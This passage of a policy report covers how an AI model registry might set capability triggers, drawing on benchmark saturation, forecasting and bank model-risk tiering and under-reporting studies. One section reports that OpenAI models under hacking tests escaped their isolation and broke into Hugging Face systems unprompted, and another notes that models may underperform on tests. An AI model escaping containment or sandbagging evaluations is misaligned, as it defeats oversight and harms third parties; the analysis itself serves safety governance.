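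Most of the thresholds describe abilities in words. For example, Anthropic's framework included a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. The frameworks of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, emphasized numerical benchmarks more.

These differences would affect who has to register. OpenAI measured a model's help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might not meet the threshold if a rival had already released an equally capable one. A registry that relied on each company's thresholds could therefore list only one of two equally dangerous models.

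The law in California and the EU currently leaves developers largely free to set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects companies that sign it to set measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Including an unreached tier is useful because it makes a developer describe the next level of danger before its model reaches it.

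The Commission can designate models under the AI Act's capability standard, which specifies no benchmark or score, though the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. Because the standard is relative to the most advanced models, it rises over time, just as a threshold set ten points below the best score on the index would. The compute threshold is fixed, so the EU combines the two approaches.

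### Testing before anyone uses the model

A model's capabilities cannot be tested until the model exists. If the law requires tests only before release, the developer may have used the model internally for weeks or months before testing it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026 some of the company's earlier models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they got round the controls meant to isolate them. According to the paper, nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. The harm occurred during the kind of test that a capability trigger would require, so officials would need to know about such a model before the test began and set conditions for isolating it.

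Waiting until release is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI points out that users can remove these models' safeguards and share copies, and that the developer cannot reverse this. If a test result arrived a month after release, officials would learn what people might do with the model, but nobody could recall the model.

Developers can test models before using them internally. OpenAI, for example, requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before staff may use it. A registry could require capability tests at the same point. It would then include some models that never reach the market, which McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it would also cover models that companies use only for their own research.

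### Benchmarks that become too easy

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, lasted 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, the technology news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

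The index formula shows that a benchmark becomes less precise as scores approach 100 percent. The expected score rises with capability at a rate of α × p × (1 − p), which is 0.25α when a model gets half the tasks right and 0.0475α when it gets 95 percent right. The same error in the score therefore produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95 percent as at 50 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example based on Tier 4, using a deliberately simple model in which a score of 50 percent implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored above 95 percent, but the full index put its capability at only 169.

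Saturation is less of a problem for a fixed threshold than for a moving one. If developers must register any model that scores above 50 percent, a model that scores 97 percent still has to register. A moving threshold has to separate the best models from one another, which a saturated test cannot do. But before long most new models will exceed the fixed threshold too, and officials will not be able to tell from the scores which ones need attention.

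A model can also score well by remembering answers from its training data. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. The new test gave considerably stronger evidence of the model's capability, but OpenAI had to find the problem and build the replacement itself.

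Legislation moves too slowly to keep replacing benchmarks. *Legal Considerations* estimates that an American agency needs several months to several years to change a rule through the usual public consultation, and a new benchmark may saturate in that time too. The same paper notes that US export controls once defined supercomputers by their operating speed. Officials had to raise the threshold repeatedly, and the measure eventually became so outdated that the controls did little for several years. A law would last longer if it named the ability and left an agency to choose the test. The agency could also combine benchmarks, as Epoch AI does, so that it could retire one without starting a new scale.

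### Tools and hidden ability

A test measures a model together with the software around it. A developer might test a model that can only write text, and a customer might later connect it to a web browser, a code library and several copies of itself. The 2023 order tried to allow for this by including models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. That wording was sensible, but it required testers to guess what other people might add.

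The work on Zero Energy suggests a partial solution, because the models built some of the tools they needed. If testers give a model a programming environment and enough time, they may not have to foresee every tool a customer could supply. They should still repeat the test when much better software becomes available.

Models may also perform below their real ability in tests, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

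### Forecasts, margins and repeated tests

Supporters of capability triggers can use forecasts to address the problem of late results. A developer can test smaller models built in the same way, or copies of the main model saved during training, and project the results forward. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 included a similar rule. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This clause would have covered more efficient models as methods improved, and developers could have applied it before training. Legislators later narrowed the bill by removing the clause and adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

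Forecasts of particular abilities have a mixed record. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

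The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, says in *The AI security landscape* that the cyber abilities of models like these fit a long-standing trend and were not a surprise. Its members have an interest in appearing predictable, though people can also fit different trends to the same data. AISI's figures are more useful for designing a trigger because they show how wrong a forecast can be after only a few months. Such forecasts still seem good enough to justify a provisional entry, which officials could correct after testing.

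A simpler option is a safety margin: a registry could require an entry once tests can no longer rule out the ability. OpenAI used this standard for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and took another 25 days to conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

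With a threshold at an index score of 160, four models in the September data would have required registration. With a margin that also covered every model whose 90 percent range extended above 160, the number would have been seven. Three extra forms are a small burden if registration is only a listing.

Repeated testing can detect changes in capability after the first result. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on AISI's older network range, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

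A fixed testing timetable would be too slow for the leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and 29 days later could not rule out that its next model was Critical. Tests every six months could easily have missed the change, so a registry would do better to require them before internal use, before release and after any major update. Running the tests costs little, as twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price come to about $2,000. Building new ones is harder. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the first models to beat it did so on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

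## How banks sort models by risk

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on where people use it and how much they rely on it. Banks consider both factors when they assign the models in their inventories to tiers.

In *Model risk tiering*, Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian describe how banks sort models by risk. They draw on their experience as consultants and former bank supervisors, so they can say which practices are common but not how many banks use them. There is little other public evidence. Eighteen banks took part in a survey of tiering, but only they may see the results, according to Global Credit Data's *GCD Model Tiering Survey Results Released* (2024).

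Most banks sort their models into a few tiers, typically three or four. Few rank every model, because an exact ranking would change more often and improve few decisions. A bank assigns a model to a tier based on how likely the model is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. Lenders assess loans in much the same way, by the chance of default and the resulting loss.

### A tree of yes-or-no questions

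A few banks use a decision tree. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce one that Mankotia and Joshi proposed in 2013, in which the user answers up to three questions to reach one of five outcomes.

| Does the model measure risk, price or value? | Does the bank use it for critical decisions, or for regulatory or financial reporting? | Is the exposure above the threshold? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | Not asked | Low |
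| Yes | No | No | Low |
| Yes | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High |

Exposure here means the face value of the loans or investments that the model covers. A model used to choose which households receive an advertising leaflet leaves the tree at the first question. A model used to value a large bond portfolio for the bank's published accounts continues to the high tier.

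Anyone in the bank can follow such a decision tree and see why a model was placed in its tier. But each question allows only two answers. If most of a bank's models measure risk, price or value, the first question barely separates them, and too many can end up in the higher tiers.

The first question can also end the assessment too early. If the Wells Fargo mortgage tool only added up fees and compared the total with a limit, a reviewer could have decided that it did not measure risk, price or value. The tool would then have gone into the low tier without anyone having to ask how many borrowers it affected.

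### Adding up points

Scorecards are more common. The sample scorecard in *Model risk tiering* has four weighted factors: the amount of money the model covers, its use in reporting or in detecting money laundering, its complexity, and how staff operate it. The weighted scores add up to at most 100 points.

The operational factor has a weight of 10 percent. Half of it depends on whether staff run the model on software that they manage themselves, such as a spreadsheet, which scores 1, or on an application controlled by the IT department, which scores 0. The other half depends on the number of users, in four bands. A model that runs on a spreadsheet and falls in the second band for users gets

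(1 × 50% + 2/4 × 50%) × 10% = 7.5%

or 7.5 points. Moving it to an IT-controlled application would take off 5 of them.

A model needs 50 points for tier 2 and 80 for tier 1, the highest. One sample model scores 59, which would normally put it in tier 2. But the bank uses it in capital stress tests, and the scorecard puts every model used that way in tier 1, whatever its score.

Another model scores 33. The head of model risk adds 10 points, which brings it to 43 and leaves it in tier 3. The scorecard allows the head to add up to 50, so the head could have moved this model to tier 1 if worried enough about it. Some banks similarly let the head of model risk raise a model's tier but never lower it.

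The points look more precise than they are. A bank usually picks the weights by judgement and adjusts them until the tiers seem reasonable to managers. If it already has tiers, it may use statistics to find weights that reproduce them. A scorecard therefore helps the bank apply its existing opinions consistently, which is useful, but it provides little independent evidence that they are right.

Some of the inputs are proxies too. Ideally a bank would estimate how much damage the worst possible error in a model could do. Kiritz and colleagues report that experts who try this often get a very large number, or one they cannot estimate precisely, and then struggle to settle their disagreements. Many banks instead use something easier to observe, such as portfolio size, and lose some useful information.

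The stress-test rule shows how much a model's official use can matter. Many banks consider accounting and regulatory reporting the riskiest uses, and examiners may press banks to put every stress-test model in the top risk tier. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a US financial association, 88 percent of respondents used top-tier models to estimate future loan losses for their accounts, and 80 percent used them to manage the balance between assets and liabilities.

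Banks disagree more about models that they use to advise clients. Most treat these uses as an important source of risk, but some leave them outside their model controls. The investment firm AXA Rosenberg concealed a model error and, in the resulting case, paid $217 million to clients and a $25 million fine. It then lost most of the money it managed.

### Why ratings leave out safeguards

Most banks base tiers on inherent risk, the risk before anyone takes steps to reduce it. If a bank instead used residual risk, the risk that remains after those steps, a model's rating would depend on the oversight it was supposed to determine. An unchecked model would get a high rating, so staff would examine it closely and fix its faults. The rating would then fall, staff would check the model less, and new faults could build up until the rating rose again.

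Residual ratings also make it hard to compare reviewed and unreviewed models. If known faults add to the score, a model may look worse only because it has been reviewed. This matters most when a bank first introduces tiers, since much of its inventory may still await validation. A scoring method Keenan proposed in 2015 includes the quality of a model's controls and depends heavily on validation results, which such a bank would not have.

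The two kinds of risk are hard to separate in practice. The sample scorecard gives spreadsheet models extra points partly because spreadsheets have weaker controls. Kiritz and colleagues think a bank should count controls this way only if a model's tier is unlikely to affect those controls. ProSight found that 49 percent of institutions reconsider a model's risk rating when its vendor fails to meet their standards for documentation, validation or testing. A missing document may show that the bank understood the model less well than it had assumed, but it does not make the model more dangerous.

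Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), asks banks to consider both inherent and residual risk. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, inherent risk determines how often reviewers examine a model, how much documentation it needs and who must approve it. Residual risk is useful in reports to senior managers, but OSFI does not expect banks to base their oversight on it. A bank can still restrict a model's use if reviewers find a weakness.

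An AI registry would have the same reason to use inherent risk. If safeguards could bring a model below the trigger, a developer could avoid registration by describing its safeguards as excellent, and officials would lack the information to check that claim.

### High risk compared with what?

Banks usually assign a model to a risk tier by comparing it with their other models. A model that covers $300 million of loans would surely rank near the top at a bank with $1 billion in assets, because those loans are 30 percent of everything the bank owns. At a bank with $1 trillion in assets, they are 0.03 percent, and the same model might rank near the bottom, even though a mistake could hurt as many borrowers.

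This suits a bank with a fixed number of reviewers that wants to send them where they are most useful. Larger banks also tend to require more work at every tier, which makes up for some of the difference.

Relative ratings cause trouble when a model moves from one company to another. A global bank may rate a model low because it matters little to the group, even though a small foreign subsidiary depends on it. OSFI warned in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that a parent company's rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary or foreign branch. The guideline therefore requires institutions to separately rate any model they get from outside.

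For the same reason, a public authority could not learn much by counting top-tier models across companies. A company with only harmless models would still have some in its top tier, and a company with many dangerous ones might put some of them in a middle tier.

### How full the top tier should be

When banks first calibrate a scorecard, they often find too many models in the highest tier. Kiritz and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for a system with three or four tiers. A tier with fewer than about 10 percent of the models is probably too narrow to be useful, and a higher tier with more than about 30 to 40 percent is probably too broad. A bank outside these limits should usually adjust its scorecard, but one that reuses a few models for many purposes may have good reason for a large top tier.

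Crowding matters because the tier determines the work. In RMA's 2024 survey, half of the banks validated their highest-risk models every two years. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five. Take a bank with 175 models, the survey's average, that follows this timetable:

- with a third of its models in each tier, it carries out about 60 validations a year;
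- with 70 percent in the top tier and 15 percent in each of the others, it carries out about 75;
- with every model in the top tier, it carries out about 88.

If its top tier were crowded, this bank would lose more than half of the savings from sorting its models into tiers, even before counting how much deeper top-tier validations go.

Some banks save less than this arithmetic suggests. Besides validation, which is more rigorous, banks carry out formal reviews, and the frequency of these hardly varies by tier. In the RMA survey, more than 90 percent of banks reviewed their highest-risk models once a year, and just over 80 percent reviewed the rest as often. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. Others have cut back, and about 30 percent of institutions told ProSight that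 they do not validate their lowest-risk models at all.

RMA also found that models split almost evenly, on average, among high, moderate and low risk. This is very weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. A third is within the recommended range for a top tier, so banks that adjust their scorecards until the distribution looks sensible could get roughly equal thirds from almost any set of models. An absolute scale would produce that split only by coincidence. The average may also mask big differences between banks, since one with most of its models in the top tier would offset one with most in the bottom tier.

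The listed models may not be typical either. Kiritz and colleagues expect that most models missing from an inventory would belong in the lower tiers, because people are more likely to forget unimportant tools. Suppose a bank has 120 models but has listed only 90, with 30 each in the high, medium and low tiers. If the missing 30 are all low-risk, completing the inventory would reduce the high-risk share from a third to a quarter without making any model safer.

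Adjusting the tiers to spread models reasonably across them is a sensible way to divide up reviewers' time. It would be a poor way to decide which AI models a government should know about, because the number of dangerous models does not depend on how many register entries officials can read.

### One model, several uses

A bank rates a model together with its use, and many scorecards give more weight to the use than to the design. This raises the question of how to rate a model with several uses. For example, a model that estimates house prices might help the bank set mortgage terms and help its marketing department choose where to advertise.

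Some banks rate each use of a model separately. A house-price model would then have a high rating for mortgages and a low one for marketing, and the higher rating would often determine how much checking the model gets. More commonly, a bank gives each model a single tier that takes all its uses into account. Separate ratings make more sense if the bank also validates each use separately.

Because ratings depend heavily on use, a bank can often estimate a model's tier before anyone builds it. The future owner knows what the model is for and roughly how much business it will cover. Developers often ask for a provisional tier so they can prepare the right tests and documents. Being able to estimate the tier this early is an advantage over a capability trigger, which requires a model to test or at least a forecast of the test results.

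The estimate can become inaccurate if staff rely on the model more than expected or the business grows quickly. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects British banks to record each model's intended use in the inventory and compare it with the actual use. In Canada, OSFI expects banks to reconsider a rating when a model's use, data or infrastructure changes materially or its performance worsens.

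However, Kiritz and colleagues warn that a bank's staff may lose confidence in the whole system if models keep changing tiers. Moving a model to a higher tier means more work for everyone involved, while moving it to a lower one can make people feel that their earlier work was wasted.

### Materiality in SR 26-2

The American guidance of April 2026 combines a model's exposure and purpose into a single idea, materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about the kind of work the model does. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

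Either a model's exposure or its purpose can be enough to make it important. A model that covers a small portfolio may need rigorous checks if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement. The regulators set no thresholds and give no formula for combining the two, so each bank has to decide how much a minor purpose should offset a large exposure.

SR 26-2 separates inherent risk from materiality. Its definition of inherent risk covers only the model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and data, whereas Kiritz and colleagues and OSFI also include how the bank uses the model. A very complicated model that chooses which customers receive a brochure has high inherent risk and low materiality under SR 26-2, but a Canadian bank might reasonably give it a low inherent risk rating overall. Any registry law that used the term "inherent risk" would need to define it.

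Even when a bank considers a model immaterial, it should watch for conditions that could make the model material later. This is a good reason to keep low-rated models on a list, since a bank is unlikely to notice that a model it has forgotten has become important.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks banks to give each model two ratings, one for materiality and one for complexity. Seven of the 26 respondents to its consultation thought the draft was too prescriptive and its many factors could make tiering hard to understand. The PRA let firms choose which factors to use but kept the complexity rating, because complex models tend to be more uncertain.

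A simple tool with great influence can still get a high materiality rating in Britain, but the American definition of a model may keep it off the list.

### The bank that validated everything

Kiritz and colleagues describe an unnamed bank that checked every model to the same high standard. The work overwhelmed its large validation unit, and the delays seriously disrupted the bank's business.

The bank then tried to reduce the problem by removing all non-statistical models from its framework, including the models based on expert judgement that it used for stress tests and for detecting money laundering. This caused significant trouble with supervisors. The single standard may also have led staff to leave many low-risk models unreported. This is only a suspicion, but if listing a minor tool means months of waiting for a full validation, its owner has a strong reason to argue that it isn't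 a model.

This is one anecdote, and the bank might have had other problems too, but it suggests that the bank tried the wrong remedy. The bank could have kept the whole list and asked for much less work on the minor entries, which would have reduced both the backlog and people's reason to hide models.

Banks can also fail to check simple but very risky models rigorously. Kiritz and colleagues have heard of firms where this led to severe regulatory problems and damaged their reputations.

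OSFI will let Canadian banks manage the workload by judging a model's risk before they list it. A bank must look for all its models, but its inventory needs to include only those whose inherent risk is more than negligible. During the consultation, banks and others asked OSFI to narrow its definition of a model, but OSFI explains in its letter that it deliberately kept the definition broad.

Some respondents had also asked whether they could exempt uses such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no direct answer and left banks to rate each use in its own context. Two banks could therefore rate the same tool differently, and both could be right if only one relied on the summaries for important decisions.

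A bank could call a model's risk negligible and then forget about the model. OSFI expects banks to approve and track any exemptions of such models from the full requirements, so an auditor should be able to find the decision and question it. In effect, a bank would keep a short list of models that need attention and a separate record of those it has exempted. The guideline is not yet in force, so nobody knows how carefully banks will record exemptions.

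### AI models rated below the bank's own minimum

Some firms' model inventories did not match their own tiering policies, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks that October. In one example, the policy set medium as the minimum complexity for AI and machine-learning models, but the inventory listed such models as low.

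The slides do not give the number of firms or the reasons. Some of the ratings may have been out of date. Model owners usually supply the information for a rating, and Kiritz and colleagues note that people interpret the same questionnaire differently however carefully a bank writes it. Some owners may have wanted less work, although the evidence for such a motive is weaker than under capital rules, where a lower risk estimate can directly save a bank money.

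The supervisor could find this kind of mismatch because a minimum rating for a whole class of models is easy to check. An official needs only the policy and the inventory, not an understanding of the models. The low ratings would have been much harder to challenge if the policy had told staff to use their judgement about complexity.

British banks are supposed to catch such errors themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to reassess a model's tier independently each time they validate it, and expects banks to review their tiering method periodically. But banks usually validate low-tier models less often, so a mistakenly low rating may take the longest to correct. At a bank that validates its low-risk models every five years, the mistake could last that long.

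Ratings can also mislead when each one is correct. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned that a bank may use identical AI techniques in several countries or portfolios and rate each model low on its own. Suppose a bank uses the same fraud-detection method in ten countries, with $400 million of business in each, and its threshold for high exposure is $1 billion. No single model reaches the threshold, but one flaw in the method could affect $4 billion of business. The bank could account for this shared risk by adding up the exposure of all models that use the same method before applying the threshold.

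SR 26-2 asks banks to consider risks that arise when models depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods. This is harder if a bank lists its AI systems separately from its other models. A reviewer who sees only one of the lists could easily miss that an AI system supplies the inputs for an ordinary credit model, or that both rely on the same faulty data. ProSight found that 59 percent of respondents' institutions kept separate lists in 2026, up from 14 percent a year earlier.

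## Under-reporting when banks measure their own risk

Bank capital rules test companies' honesty in measuring their own risk harder than tiering does, because a low estimate can save a bank money as well as work. Economists have tested that honesty by comparing banks' estimates with later defaults, trading losses and other banks' estimates.

These studies examine the risk that banks report. They do not show how many models banks leave off their inventories, because supervisors already knew about the models studied and had usually approved them.

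### How a lower estimate saves capital

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, including their customers' deposits. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, which encourages banks to take more risk with less capital than is good for everyone else. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

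The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed a common way to calculate this minimum in 1988. Under these rules, known as Basel I, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and needs capital worth 8 percent of the result:

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a struggling restaurant.

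Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates if supervisors approved their models. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. At a probability of 0.38 percent, a bank needs about €5.19 of capital for every €100 it lends without collateral. At 0.49 percent, it needs €5.85. On €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs by €66 million.

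The risk weight rises steeply with the probability of default when that probability is low, and more slowly when it is high. A small cut in the estimated probability therefore saves the most capital on the safest borrowers.

### German loans to the same firms

The best evidence on lending comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the model-based approach, because it was expensive to set up, but these large banks made about half of the loans.

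The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once. Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, and a bank had up to five years to finish. During that time, the same bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans and on fixed weights for others. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups, but a low estimate lowered the capital requirement only for the first.

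The table shows averages for the two groups from 2008 to 2012.

| | Bank's estimates set the capital | Fixed weights set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Risk estimates that determined how much capital a bank had to hold were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery. The other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

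The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks. One bank had already switched the relevant portfolio, and the other was still waiting for approval. Both were estimating the same probability of default, since a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. For the same firm in the same year, the reported probability was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital required for a typical loan by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

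Banks first switched the portfolios whose models had the most data behind them, and these models were better at telling which borrowers would default. Better models should have produced more accurate estimates, so the order of switching probably does not explain the gap. A model can therefore rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them.

Behn and colleagues also calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital if they had used actual default rates, an increase of 76 percent over the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. The 76 percent figure is much larger than 12.5 to 17.5 percent because it compares the banks' estimates with actual defaults rather than with another bank's estimates. It is also a rougher measure of under-reporting because it includes honest forecasting errors. But the same banks did not underestimate defaults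 on their other loans in those years, so bad luck is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

### Where the gap was widest

Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default to see whether banks understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. The capital figures below are per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported probability of default | Capital based on banks' estimates | Capital based on actual defaults |
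|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the first group, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted, almost nine times the reported figure. This group accounts for €24.4 billion of the missing €34.7 billion.

Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Estimates always contain errors, and a group chosen for its low estimates will include many loans whose estimates happened to be too low. By the same logic, the estimates in the last group should have been too high, yet they were also slightly too low. Comparing loans to the same firm avoids most of this problem. In that comparison, the gap was still larger for safer firms, but it was only about 7 percent larger for a fairly safe firm than for a fairly risky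 one.

Banks with less capital, and banks that depended more on income from lending, also reported lower default probabilities than other banks for the same firm in the same year. Both results fit the idea that banks lower their estimates when they need the savings. The largest of the 45 banks fit this idea less well, because they reported somewhat higher probabilities than the others.

### New loans and rival explanations

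Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the risk ratings of existing borrowers when those ratings began to affect capital requirements. Lowering them would have been the simplest way to cheat, but supervisors would probably have noticed if a bank had suddenly done so for thousands of borrowers.

The problem was mainly in new lending. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults on model-based loans made in the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on those made in the year before. Loans with fixed risk weights showed no such difference. A new loan often has no earlier rating for comparison, and a bank can lower the estimate without changing the approved model, for instance by leaving out a loan officer's doubts about the borrower's management.

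Banks may also have understated risk without intending to. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's probability of default at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percent. The first bank has to hold the least capital against the loan, so it can offer the cheapest rate and make the loan. The central bank's register then contains only the 0.3 percent estimate. Across thousands of loans, the recorded estimates would be too low.

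This is probably not the full explanation, because a bank that believed its low estimates would have had little reason to charge those borrowers higher interest rates. Rates also depend on other things, such as how likely loans are to default at the same time, and Behn and colleagues could calculate rates for only a small part of the sample. Still, the model-based loans defaulted more often in both good years and bad, which is consistent with their higher rates.

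Alternatively, banks may have seen that their models were failing but been unable to get permission to change them quickly. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But loans under the advanced version of the approach, in which banks also estimated how much they would lose after a default, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the basic version. The evidence on default probabilities alone is less clear, because in the last three years banks using the basic version underestimated them more.

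Behn and colleagues think that banks mostly used their discretion to reduce the capital they had to hold, but they do not allege fraud. The capital was too low whatever the motive, but the motive affects which remedy would work. The threat of a penalty might deter banks from deliberately under-reporting risk, but it would do little about banks that win business because they honestly underestimate it.

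### Losses larger than banks' own forecasts

Regulators can check a bank's trading forecasts sooner than its loan estimates, because trading produces a result every day. Banks summarise trading risk with a figure called value at risk. At the usual 99 percent level, a bank's losses should exceed this figure, which is called a breach, on only one trading day in a hundred.

A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but it should not have more breaches. Frequent breaches therefore suggest that the bank's forecasts were too low, however much risk it took.

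Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the forecasts and breaches of 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should average 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Their average over the whole period, 0.54, was close to the expected figure only because the many breaches during the crisis offset the few in other years.

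Breaches became more common after a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital) fell relative to its assets. A fall of one standard deviation, a measure of a typical swing, brought 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, which is more than twice the average. *Is bank risk under-reported?*, the researchers' World Economic Forum article summarising an earlier version of the study, put the increase at 1.32 against an average of 0.62.

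Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own record and with other banks in the same quarter, so a permanently poor model at one bank or a shock that hit every bank would not produce this result. They estimate that a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower understated its value at risk by roughly 20 percent, which would cut the capital it needed for trading by a fifth.

Most of the effect comes from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept the same comparisons, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Some banks may have been unprepared for the crisis, so that they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. The result held when the researchers dropped 2007, the year of the first shock, and when they allowed for each bank's recent breaches. These checks make that explanation less likely but do not exclude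 it.

### Just past the penalty threshold

Begley and colleagues used the penalties for breaches to try to separate deliberate under-reporting from incompetence. Regulators set a bank's trading capital by multiplying its reported value at risk by at least three. The multiplier stays at three for up to four breaches in the past year, rises from the fifth and reaches four at the tenth. A bank with five or more breaches must also prove that its model is sound, and supervisors may stop a bank with ten or more from using its model.

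A bank with three or fewer breaches in the last three quarters can expect to stay below the threshold if it reports carefully. A bank with four to eight can expect to cross it anyway, so it has less to lose from further breaches. If incentives matter, breaches should rise sharply from the first group to the second, whereas there is no obvious reason for model quality to change so suddenly.

In the next quarter, the banks that expected to stay below the threshold averaged 0.28 breaches, and those that expected to cross it averaged 2.38. The difference was almost as large among banks close to the threshold. When Begley and colleagues repeated the test with made-up thresholds, they found no similar jump. But only 24 observations were of banks that expected to cross the threshold, compared with 392 of banks that expected to stay below it, so the result is suggestive at best.

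The penalties can also be too small to deter a bank. Take one whose true value at risk, measured over the ten days that the rules require, is €100 million. It could report this honestly or understate it by 20 percent:

- honest report: 3 × €100 million = €300 million of capital;
- low report: 3 × €80 million = €240 million;
- low report with the highest penalty: 4 × €80 million = €320 million.

The bank saves €60 million of capital now and risks needing €20 million more than an honest bank later, unless it loses permission to use its model. A bank that is short of capital today may accept this, especially if it expects to raise money more cheaply in a year. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, similarly concluded from data on 19 banks that the penalties gave them only weak incentives to improve their models. When US regulators changed the rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better,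 US banks reported lower risk and had more breaches.

### Different estimates for the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, known as a syndicated loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The banks sharing each loan were assessing the same borrower at the same time.

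Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The probabilities of default reported by a bank with little capital and one with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The difference was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

Plosser and Santos still found the pattern after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as their general attitude to risk. Those differences could otherwise have explained it, since a cautious bank might honestly both hold more capital and expect more defaults. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans those banks had arranged. An optimistic bank should still charge its riskier borrowers more, so this suggests the banks were leaving some of what they knew out of their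 reports. However, some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, so a low estimate would reduce their required capital only later.

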